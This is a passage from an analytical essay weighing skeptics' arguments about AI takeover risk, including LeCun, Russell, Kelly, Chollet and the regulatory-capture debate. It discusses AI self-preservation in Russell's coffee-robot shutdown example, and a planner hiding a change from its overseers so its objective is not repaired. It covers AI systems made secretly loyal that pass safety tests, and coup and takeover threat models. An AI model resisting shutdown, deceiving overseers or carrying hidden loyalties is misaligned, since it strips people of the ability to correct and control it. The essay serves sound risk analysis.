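The same critic thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, she objects to the inference that a technology with gradual effects is a technology like any other. She writes that impacts may arrive gradually "at first". Diffusion also takes almost no time in one industry, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it exists. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives no protection there. And if Bostrom's treacherous turn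 is possible, a good record in minor uses is weak evidence that AI is safe in major ones.

### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun had already argued these points with Stuart Russell in October 2019, in a Facebook thread under the *Scientific American* article. The Next Web (2019) reported on the thread, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of it.

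Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, chance partly determines what happens, and some outcomes earn a reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has no built-in hatred, ambition or survival instinct. A human might switch it off first, but the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1. Pressing the button is the best policy whenever the chance of a shutdown is above zero.

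LeCun answered that only in a fantasy world would people clever enough to build superintelligent machines be stupid enough to give them such objectives. He compared the warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. In the toy model, a penalty for disabling a person can fix the problem. With a penalty of 0.05, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, so the agent leaves the human alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 10%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.90, and the agent presses the button again. A penalty bigger than the value of the coffee would stop the agent from pressing that button, but not from preventing a shutdown in other ways, such as hiding.

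LeCun also gave several other reasons not to worry:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off. This is right for errands. It doesn't help with standing instructions, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example that someone else in the thread had raised.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective. They surely would, but a machine that protects its present objective has a reason to prevent the change, so this assumes the point in dispute.
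- Any machine is limited by physics and vulnerable to attack, even by something far less intelligent, as people are to viruses. That is reassuring about one robot in a kitchen, and less so about software that can run on many computers.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Someone would have to build the defender in advance and keep it as well equipped as its target, and it would need a sound objective too.

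Zador objected that pressing the button was a peculiar solution, like solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He argued that attacking people invites retaliation, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

The best evidence in the thread came from LeCun's employer, Facebook. As an example of correcting an objective, he mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped maximising time spent in the app. Russell said this proved his case, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very intelligent but reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had noticed bad effects and changed the incentives.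 Both readings are fair, since the mistake did happen and the correction worked, but it worked because the system had no way to resist it.

By the end of the exchange, LeCun had conceded that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a system's objectives. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building an existentially dangerous system whose objective people can't change. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of everyone dying amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

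### Rules for a planner that outthinks their author

Three years later LeCun published a design in which the objective matters even more, because the machine uses it to choose its actions as it runs. The coffee robot, if built to this design, has a rule about hot drinks near children. Suppose it finds a fourth plan, to carry the toddler into the next room, shut the door, and then walk straight across. This takes 45 seconds and never brings coffee near a child, so it scores better than going round the table, which takes 55. The parents would be appalled, but the plan doesn't break their rule, which covers only hot drinks.

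If the designers add a rule against shutting children in rooms, the robot will move on to the plan with the next lowest cost. A better planner considers more plans, including ones its designers would never think of. The designers have to anticipate every bad plan that scores well, because the planner needs to find only one they missed. More intelligence also makes the robot better at understanding what the parents meant, but in this design it acts on the written costs, so its understanding makes no difference unless the costs refer to it.

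LeCun told TIME that writing guardrails is not as hard as people say, because it resembles writing laws for people. Laws do govern companies, which are more powerful than any individual, but they work partly because most people share the values behind them and judges can interpret their purpose. Even so, Russell pointed to fossil-fuel companies that had outmanoeuvred everybody else for decades. LeCun conceded that society sometimes fails to align governments and corporations, and called that a more immediate existential threat than AI. He thinks machines will be much easier to align, since engineers can edit their objectives directly.

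He also suggested using equally powerful AI to set the objectives, and compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training against a frozen one fails because the first network ends up producing a single kind of output that the judge accepts. A guardrail that relies on a fixed learned judge, such as one that recognises whether a child is in distress, could fail in the same way. The judge would have to keep training on plans it had wrongly approved, and people would have to be able to identify those plans.

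Russell proposes building a machine that is uncertain what people want. It would leave alone anything whose value to them is unclear, and it would have a reason to accept being switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood. Like LeCun, he sees an engineering solution, but he thinks engineers must abandon the fixed objective before machines become very capable, whereas LeCun expects to repair objectives as problems appear.

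Repair is clearly enough for the household robot, as long as the parents notice the shut door and change the costs. But a much more capable machine's world model would also predict the repair. Under its present costs, a future in which the parents have rewritten those costs could score worse than one in which they haven't, and the lowest-cost plan could be one that keeps the parents from finding out.

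## Kevin Kelly's case that intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly thinks that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that there is therefore no single scale on which a machine could pass us. Chollet and LeCun, by contrast, accept that machines could become more intelligent than people, but dispute what would happen next.

### Five assumptions and five replies

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also posted on his blog The Technium, Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon. He responds with five claims he thinks have more evidence.

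| What believers assume | What Kelly claims |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| AI will have a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds aren't general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit how closely other materials can imitate human thought |
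| Intelligence can expand without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Most of the essay depends on Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions. People tend to picture it as a single line that runs from small animals up to geniuses and then on to machines. Kelly compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans on the highest rung. Every species alive today, including bacteria and cockroaches, has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. If intelligence were a line, he says, someone should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a gorilla and a whale, and nobody can. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

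Machines can also be strong on one dimension of intelligence and weak on others. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a search engine beats everyone at memory, but people don't call either one superhuman. Kelly expects AIs to be "artificial aliens" that think in ways people don't. He considers this their chief asset, because some problems may need both human and AI thinking.

Kelly supports this view with the engineering rule that no design can be best at everything. He compares a machine that does every kind of thinking to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. He also thinks that what a computer can do in real time depends on what it is made of. In his view, the closest imitation of human thought would need something like living brain tissue, and making a person in nine months would be cheaper than building that.

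Kelly's claim about limits is weaker. He reasons that temperature, speed and space all seem to be finite, so intelligence probably is too, and its limit may be close to our level or even at it. But a limit can be far off. The speed of light is a limit, and it is about a million times the speed of an airliner. Kelly's own example of the calculator shows that people were not at the limit for arithmetic.

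Kelly (2017) did not claim certainty. He called his claims "heresies", and at the end of the essay he put the chance of an AI singularity above zero and agreed that engineers should try to give AI values that match ours. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't decide policy on climate or city planning. The comparison makes the odds look better known than they are, because astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, while nobody has a similar record for superhuman AI. It also leaves out that people are investing money to bring superhuman AI closer.

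### Thinkism

Kelly has used the word "thinkism" since at least 2008 for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His main example is ageing. He argues that an AI could not learn how cells age by reading every paper on them, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments on living cells, and those experiments can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

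Simulation only partly avoids the problem. A simulation runs faster than the thing it represents because it leaves out detail. Adding that detail slows it down, and Kelly thinks a model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. Simulations can therefore pick out the most promising experiments, but someone still has to do them. He applies the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion, since designing a better mind also takes data and trial and error.

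This is a good argument against the idea that a superintelligence could cure cancer in an afternoon. But Kelly grants that AI would speed up science significantly, so he disputes only that the results would be instant. The thinkism argument is less useful against takeover, because many steps in a takeover would give quick feedback. Someone who tries a stolen password, a piece of malicious code or a persuasive message usually learns within days whether it worked, and can try it on thousands of targets at once. The delays Kelly describes would slow a plan that needed a new virus or a new kind of robot, but mostly wouldn't affect one that relied on existing networks, money and machinery.

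### What he has written since ChatGPT

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Kelly described the new systems as "universal interns" that could write rough drafts and suggest code. Mollman (2023), in *Futurist Kevin Kelly says ‘there are no A.I. experts today’*, also quotes his view that AI will change society more than fire and electricity did, but the full effects will take centuries.

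Kelly's most direct answer to people who fear AI is a memo he wrote for Wired's Middle East edition in November 2024. He posted it on The Technium nine months later as *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), remarking that it still held up. He wants people to say "AIs" in the plural, because a chatbot and the system that drives a car are different machines. Governments have separate policies for machines such as aeroplanes, toasters and X-ray equipment, and he recommends the same for AIs. That is sensible for products but less useful for the models underneath them, since one large language model can write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions.

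In the same memo he repeatedly told readers that "we have time". He thought organisations would need five to ten years to absorb existing AI, even if it stopped improving at once. He accused "doomers" of believing the industry's hype, and counted only several hundred jobs lost to AI. That count was a fair reply to people who said mass unemployment had already begun, but it is no evidence about takeover, since a system that was going to seize control wouldn't necessarily cause layoffs first.

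Kelly's other reason for patience was that only the inputs to AI grow exponentially, and enormous increases in data and computing power produce modest gains in reasoning. He had made this point in 2017, when he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress. Kurzweil replied that exponential effort adds one level of ability at a time. Kelly took this as a concession, though Kurzweil still expected machines to reach human level in 2029. A machine that gains one level at a time still passes people eventually, and it may do so soon if inputs keep growing as fast as they have.

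### What he kept and what he changed

Kelly still argues that intelligence has many dimensions. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published on The Technium in September 2025, he compares intelligence to water, which people considered an element until they split it. He asked ChatGPT to list the elements of thought, and it suggested 49, including kinds of perception, reasoning and learning. He doubts the list is right and expects all current theories of intelligence, including his own, to prove badly wrong.

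His estimate of what machines can do has changed much more. In The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he divides human intelligence into three main parts:

- Knowledge reasoning, which comes from reading. He says language models already "greatly" exceed people here, and that one model can supply "a whole country of PhD experts".
- World sense, a grasp of how objects behave in space and time. Machines have some of it, and he thinks Waymo's cars already drive better than people. But most AIs lack the common sense of a five-year-old, which is why there are so few robots.
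- Continuous learning, the ability to improve on the job. He says machines have almost none, because a chatbot forgets a correction by the next conversation.

Kelly doesn't present any of this as a retraction, and some of it isn't one, because he wrote in 2017 that machines would exceed people on some dimensions. But he also expected hundreds of new kinds of mind, "none that will be general purpose". A program that can supply a country's worth of experts is general at least across everything people have written down. He had also asked why humans couldn't be at the maximum, and his newer claims imply that in knowledge they aren't.

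He seems to have dropped much of the argument about brain tissue too. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, another 2026 post on The Technium, he writes that our brains "seem to be 'merely' neural nets too". He suspects that making language models bigger will bring diminishing returns, and that creativity will need continuous learning or a different design. So the obstacle to human-level AI is now mostly missing software, which someone might write. He expects the next "sudden quantum jump" in capabilities when someone solves continuous learning, which makes it hard to be sure that we have time.

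Kelly also admits to being surprised. He points out that computer scientists once believed neural networks would never do what they now do, and he expects the networks to keep surprising people. *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994 and mostly stands by it* (Toohey, 2026) reports that he sees language models as proof of the thesis of that book, *Out of Control*, that complex abilities can emerge from the bottom up.

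Kelly still rejects the idea that a single machine will take over. In September 2026, the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, he told the historian Nils Gilman why he believes in neither "heaven" nor "hell", in Gilman's words (*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, 2026). In an October 2026 blog post, he imagines the world in fifty years and thinks that most AI being invisible is likelier than "one huge AI in the sky" (opening carried by RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated relay of his blog).

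He expects much of this in less than fifty years. Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026) reports a talk he gave in China on 22 September, in which he predicted that within five years 99% of AI will have no contact with people, and agents will call on, trade with and negotiate with other agents. This would leave little room for a lone superintelligence, but people would see almost nothing of what their machines do. Carlsmith's argument about many badly aligned agents fits that world well.

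### Winning without being ahead on everything

A blogger at The New Atlantis who dislikes Kelly's brand of futurism praised the essay for exposing "false reification", the mistake of treating intelligence as one bounded thing. The criticism is fair against anyone who ranks a mouse, a physicist and a future machine on a single scale without saying what the scale measures.

But "smarter than humans" can have a meaning even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. A machine that is better than people at every ability is ahead of them, however those abilities are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is demanding in nearly the same way, since it requires a machine to be far ahead "in virtually all domains of interest", and it already assumes that intelligence has many dimensions.

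Kelly thinks no machine will meet this standard because of the rule about trade-offs. A general tool is often worse at a given job than a specialised one, as a Swiss army knife is a worse corkscrew than a corkscrew, but people are generalists too, so a machine only has to beat them, not be the best possible machine at anything. Trade-offs are strictest when resources are fixed. The brain runs on about 25 watts, as Kelly notes, while a company can give a machine thousands of times as much power. A company can also combine several specialised programs in one system, which is how Kelly expects commercial AIs to work.

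A machine could be dangerous well before it met Bostrom's definition. In Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly*, a forum thread about the essay, one reader objected that all of Kelly's points could be true of an AI that was still exceedingly dangerous. Invented scores out of 100 show why:

| Ability | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 60 | 90 |
| Persuasion | 70 | 85 |
| Speed | 20 | 95 |
| Handling objects | 95 | 20 |
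| Physical common sense | 90 | 50 |
| Learning on the job | 85 | 20 |
| Average | 70 | 60 |

The person has the higher average, and each side leads on three abilities. On Kelly's view it would be silly to call either of them smarter. A contest, however, gives the abilities weights. On planning, persuasion and speed, the AI averages 90 and the person 50, a lead of 40 points. On the other three, it averages 30 and the person 90, a deficit of 60. If *w* is the share of the contest that depends on those last three, the AI's overall lead is

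40(1 − *w*) − 60*w* = 40 − 100*w*

so it wins whenever *w* is below 40%. In a struggle over a company's computer accounts, *w* might be 10%, and the AI wins by 30 points. In keeping a power station running for a year, *w* might be 70%, and it loses by 30.

Kelly's defenders can reasonably say that a lasting takeover is more like the power station, because somebody has to repair the machines for as long as it lasts. People who describe takeover as a battle of wits tend to overlook this obstacle. But an AI that is persuasive or has money can get people to do the repairs. The AI's weak points might also improve. If engineers solved continuous learning and the AI's score for it rose from 20 to 95, its deficit on the last three abilities would shrink to 35 points. It would then win whenever *w* was below about 53%, and its plain average would be higher than the person's.

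Kelly's squirrels are a real example of the same point. They are better than we are at remembering where acorns are buried, but people decide whether to cut down the woods where the squirrels live.

### Whether broad gains refute him

Kelly's picture could also be wrong if the many abilities rose and fell together, as they partly do among people. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so one number can summarise a good deal about a person's abilities. Abilities also seem to rise together in leading AI models, since a new model usually beats its predecessor at mathematics, programming and general knowledge at once. A single index built from many benchmarks, like Epoch's, would be of little use to researchers if the scores moved independently.

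AI models tend to improve on many benchmarks together, which counts against the strong version of Kelly's claim, that getting better at one kind of thinking means getting worse at another. It is weaker evidence against his more modest claim that the abilities are separate. Phone cameras, screens and batteries are separate components, but they all improve almost every year because the same companies spend money on all of them. AI companies similarly give each new model more computing power and more practice on whatever customers and test-makers value. Most benchmarks also consist of problems on a screen, so they largely measure the first of Kelly's three modes.

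The ARC tests are good evidence for Kelly's view. Language models kept failing ARC's first puzzles even as they grew much larger, which would be very unlikely if intelligence were a single ability. But the gap closed quickly once models began to adapt, so abilities can be separate without staying at very different levels for long. The remaining gaps are therefore a poor basis for safety, because a machine that improves at everything at once can end up ahead of people on most of what matters without having general intelligence.

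The gap remains widest in physical skill, and Kelly has a bet about it. He wrote in September 2026 that Craig Mod had felt sure robots would soon play basketball better than people. Kelly called the prediction reasonable but apparently took the other side.

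## Misuse, monopoly and regulatory capture as the real dangers

Kelly thinks people have time to adjust to AI. Chollet and LeCun are less relaxed, but they worry about how people will use it. Chollet has mainly warned about companies that use AI to manipulate the public. LeCun fears that a few firms will control AI, helped by laws that politicians pass in the name of safety.

### The feed as a control loop

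In March 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had worked for Donald Trump's election campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the loss of privacy was the lesser problem. In a Twitter thread that VentureBeat reported, he described Facebook as a company that built psychological profiles of over two billion people, ran large experiments on their behaviour and wanted the best AI in the world. He asked people working in AI not to help it. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) quotes his claim that Facebook was "in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview".

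Chollet reasoned that a news feed can both observe people and act on them. The company sees what a user reads and shares, chooses what to show next, and sees how the user responds. A learning algorithm can repeat this until it finds the posts that produce the behaviour the company wants. It doesn't have to understand politics, because it can try different posts on millions of people and keep whatever works. None of this requires human-level AI, so he could worry about it while thinking AGI was remote.

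Chollet published the essay *What Worries Me About AI* less than a week after the thread, and four months after his essay against the intelligence explosion. The summary on his website is that developers should not use AI to manipulate their users, and should give it to them as a tool for gaining more control over their own lives. He doesn't seem to have published a warning on that scale since, though he complained in 2019 about feeds that maximise engagement and remarked in 2024 that people could use AGI for harm. His site still lists "steerable recommendation engines" among the things he wants to see, but most of what he now says in public is about ARC and the route to AGI.

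"In control" was too strong a description of the feeds of 2018, because there is little evidence that feeds influence people that much. In 2012 Facebook changed the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' feeds for a week, and the users' own posts changed by roughly one emotional word in a thousand. In late 2020 academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for tens of thousands of users, whose political attitudes had hardly changed after three months. Neither experiment tested deliberate persuasion aimed at one person at a time, which is closer to what Chollet feared and which chatbots make much easier.

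Chollet's employer competed with Facebook for advertising and owned YouTube, whose recommendations raise the same worry. The company he was warning about employed LeCun.

### LeCun's charge of October 2023

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, Altman told US senators that the government should license the most powerful models. LeCun thought the warnings served the lobbying.

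On 29 October, just before the British government's summit on AI safety, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", meaning that they wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. His post, reproduced by DailyAI, was a reply to Max Tegmark, a physicist whose institute had organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He also wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

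The developer of an open model publishes its trained weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run, study or change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants soon. He argues that if fear leads governments to restrict open models, only a few companies in China and on the US West Coast will offer assistants, and they will control everyone's "digital diet". He considers the consequences for democracy and cultural diversity much worse than anything the machines might do on their own.

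Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Andrew Ng accused the big companies of much the same thing that week, and Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. According to The Decoder, LeCun also claimed that most academics supported open research and that Hinton, Bengio and Russell were exceptions. He may have been right about the numbers, but most academics had not studied takeover risk.

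Two days after his post, LeCun and Ng were among more than seventy people who signed a statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society naive at best and dangerous at worst. In December Meta and IBM launched an alliance of companies and universities in favour of open AI. Fortune (2023) quotes Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology calling it "completely irresponsible" to release open models while there were no guardrails.

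### Openness and misuse

Carlton's objection is a problem for anyone who fears both monopoly and misuse, because publishing a model's weights reduces the danger of monopoly but increases the danger of misuse. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul this October that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That works while only the developer holds the weights, but someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it to give those answers for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

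In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun replied that companies were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation. The case gives some support to both sides, because keeping Claude's weights secret did not prevent the attack, but Anthropic could notice it and close the attackers' accounts. No company could have done that if the attackers had been running an open model on their own computers.

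LeCun's suspicion may have been reasonable, but the incident was also a case of people using AI as a weapon, and someone who thinks misuse is the real danger would expect more cases like it.

### What the companies lobbied for

Some of the early evidence supports LeCun. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had been wrong to publish its research openly and that everyone would soon see why. But he admitted that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Fortune, 2023). Altman's proposal for licences would also have suited a company that could easily afford one. He told the senators that he didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but that they would still have to "comply with things".

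The best test came in 2024, when the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down any copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or an attack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

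If the leading firms had wanted rules to keep competitors out, they could have backed California's SB 1047, since hardly anyone else could afford to build the models it covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, and smaller models could be just as dangerous.

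Two of the three companies LeCun had accused also opposed SB 1047. His argument against the bill was better than his argument about their motives. He said that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave research alone, and that developers would stop publishing models if they were liable for what others did with them. Under the bill, a copy that someone else had adapted for less than $10 million still counted as the original developer's model. A company that sells access can monitor its users, but one that publishes weights can't, so the same duty of care burdened Meta much more than OpenAI, whether or not anyone intended that.

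The following year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the biggest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with lighter duties for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. It is hard to call the law a barrier to small competitors, and it doesn't stop anyone from publishing model weights.

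The biggest campaign spenders on AI in 2025 and early 2026 were also working to prevent rules, which is another way for companies to capture rulemaking. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has denounced regulatory capture in AI, runs a firm that helped start the political fund Leading the Future in August 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to it personally. The fund started with more than $100 million, which it spends opposing state AI laws and candidates who favour them. Meta set up its own fund for California. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

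OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026 fits LeCun's charge better than anything since Altman's testimony, but it has other explanations. OpenAI had already said in 2024 that it wanted federal rules in place of state ones, and it had just spent the summer explaining why its agents had broken into another company. Whether its proposal would exclude competitors depends on details such as who would need permission to train or publish a model. In the same month Trump and six AI and chip companies agreed on safety commitments. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes these as voluntary and non-binding, so they can't exclude competitors.

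People can share LeCun's distrust of the companies and still want regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What a motive proves

In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blamed the recent incidents with rogue agents on bad engineering (Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that regulatory capture worries him more than extinction does. He also thinks the warnings themselves do harm. In May he told Axios that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction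 (Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026)).

He has explained the warnings in several ways that are hard to reconcile. Capacity reports that in the Axios interview he told people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He told Fortune that telling the public AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be true if the executives exaggerate what AI can do to sell it, and exaggerate the danger to get laws passed. But this is harder to believe given the laws they lobbied against.

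LeCun's opinion of Amodei has changed too. In June 2025 he offered two explanations for why Amodei worked on AGI while warning about it, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and trusted nobody else with the technology. In the Fortune interview LeCun called Amodei deluded and crazy, but also honest, as Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out. The columnist thinks an honest man with something to sell may be the most dangerous kind, because he can believe what he says and still profit from it. That is a fair point about influence, but if Amodei believes his own warnings, LeCun can no longer explain them by commercial motive and has to show that they are mistaken.

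LeCun has interests of his own. When he made the charge in 2023, he worked for Meta, whose AI strategy relied on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted. A law against publishing model weights would have hurt Meta more than any other large American company. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion this year at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia and Jeff Bezos among the investors (Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026)). The company is betting that world models will replace the language models its competitors sell. Having such interests doesn't make LeCun wrong about open models or Anthropic wrong about takeover.

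What a motive does is make a statement less informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a company would warn about it 80% of the time whether it was real or not. The company's warning then tells them nothing, and they should stay at 10%. Now suppose a researcher with nothing to sell would give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After hearing it, they should move to

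(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

These numbers are invented, but the warning doesn't make the danger less likely in either case. Even if we ignored the companies, there would still be warnings from Hinton, who gave up his job, and Bengio, who is a professor. LeCun has to answer them by saying that sincere people can be wrong together, and he does say that "paranoia" has spread inside the AI companies through effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes extinction risk very seriously. Groups do fall into shared errors, including groups that are confident nothing will go wrong, and plenty of executives in the industry have had that confidence. In June 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wasn't worried about AGI at all.

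Anthropic's planned stock market flotation offers another small test of whether it means its warnings. Common Dreams, citing Reuters, reports that the draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that could resist being shut down. Investors can sue over what a prospectus says, which discourages hype, but they can also sue over what it leaves out, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The warning also doesn't show that Anthropic will act on it. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, so any pause would be very expensive.

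### Strong enough to seize a country with

AI would have to be extremely capable to let one company or faction dominate everyone else. Someone who fears that outcome can't consistently argue that AI will be too weak to do much harm when nobody controls it.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to LeCun's usual version of the fear. A company that controls what people read has a great deal of power because it owns the channel, even if its AI is no better than a good assistant. Press barons had some of this power without AI. Chollet's version avoids the objection for the same reason. The objection applies only to skeptics who fear something closer to permanent rule by a few people, as LeCun's language about catastrophe sometimes suggests he does.

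Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups considers systems that outperform the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI that did their jobs under one person's control would remove that limit and make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective.

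The report's second concern is that someone could build AI to be secretly loyal to them. In its fictional example, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells them to build the same hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to its successor. The systems pass their safety tests, and the armed forces buy drones and communications networks that depend on them. When the president gives an order the project head dislikes, robots surround the White House. He needs to control only part of the military, because real coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest from intervening.

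Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. This is the most extreme form of LeCun's fear and the best argument for open models, because a coup of this kind depends on a big lead over everyone else. Open models would help less if power came from running millions of copies, since whoever owned the most computers would still have the largest AI workforce.

Each step of this story works almost as well without the man in charge. If the robots can hold a capital for him against everybody else, they can also hold it against him. Tests that missed a loyalty he had planted could also miss a goal that nobody intended, and systems that pass the loyalty on to their successors could pass on the goal too. The same defences would help in both cases, such as independent audits of what models are trying to do, monitoring of what they do inside the companies, and security strict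 enough to stop insiders from tampering with training.

The skeptics' best reply is that the desire for power comes from the person using the AI. A tank is strong enough to take a television station, but nobody worries that a tank will do it by itself. People who want power have always existed and will use whatever is available, whereas a machine that wants power is still a hypothesis. On this view, it is consistent to think that AI will be strong enough for a coup and that somebody might well attempt one, but that the AI would not do so without them. The coup scenario even gives this reply some support, since a plotter who succeeded would have shown that his machines did as he told them.

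This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on humans keeping control of the AI. The skeptic can no longer rely on AI being weak, or on armies and institutions resisting it, because in the coup scenario those armies and institutions have already been defeated. The human's instructions may also be vague, as they were when companies set their feeds to maximise engagement. A plotter who orders his AI systems to keep him in power gives them a goal with no end date and reasons to remove anyone who might interfere.

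A plotter would also have to give up the usual safeguards. Most people would refuse to help him, so few people could check what the machines were doing, and he would have to trust the machines more than any honest developer needs to. Chollet thought someone would have to build certain features into an AI to make it dangerous. A plotter would want one of them, the power to act without a human in between, and a loyalty hidden from everyone else is close to another, values of its own.

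## Researchers who revised both the date and the danger

In the first half of 2023, two years before Chollet brought his date forward, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter cut their estimates much more sharply than he did and also became frightened. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had long been a skeptic. All three were reacting mainly to ChatGPT and GPT-4, the kind of language model Chollet considered a detour, but they had different reasons for linking an earlier date to greater danger.

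### Hinton and the digital learner

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left partly because of his age and partly because he no longer believed, as he long had, that computer models were less powerful than the brain.

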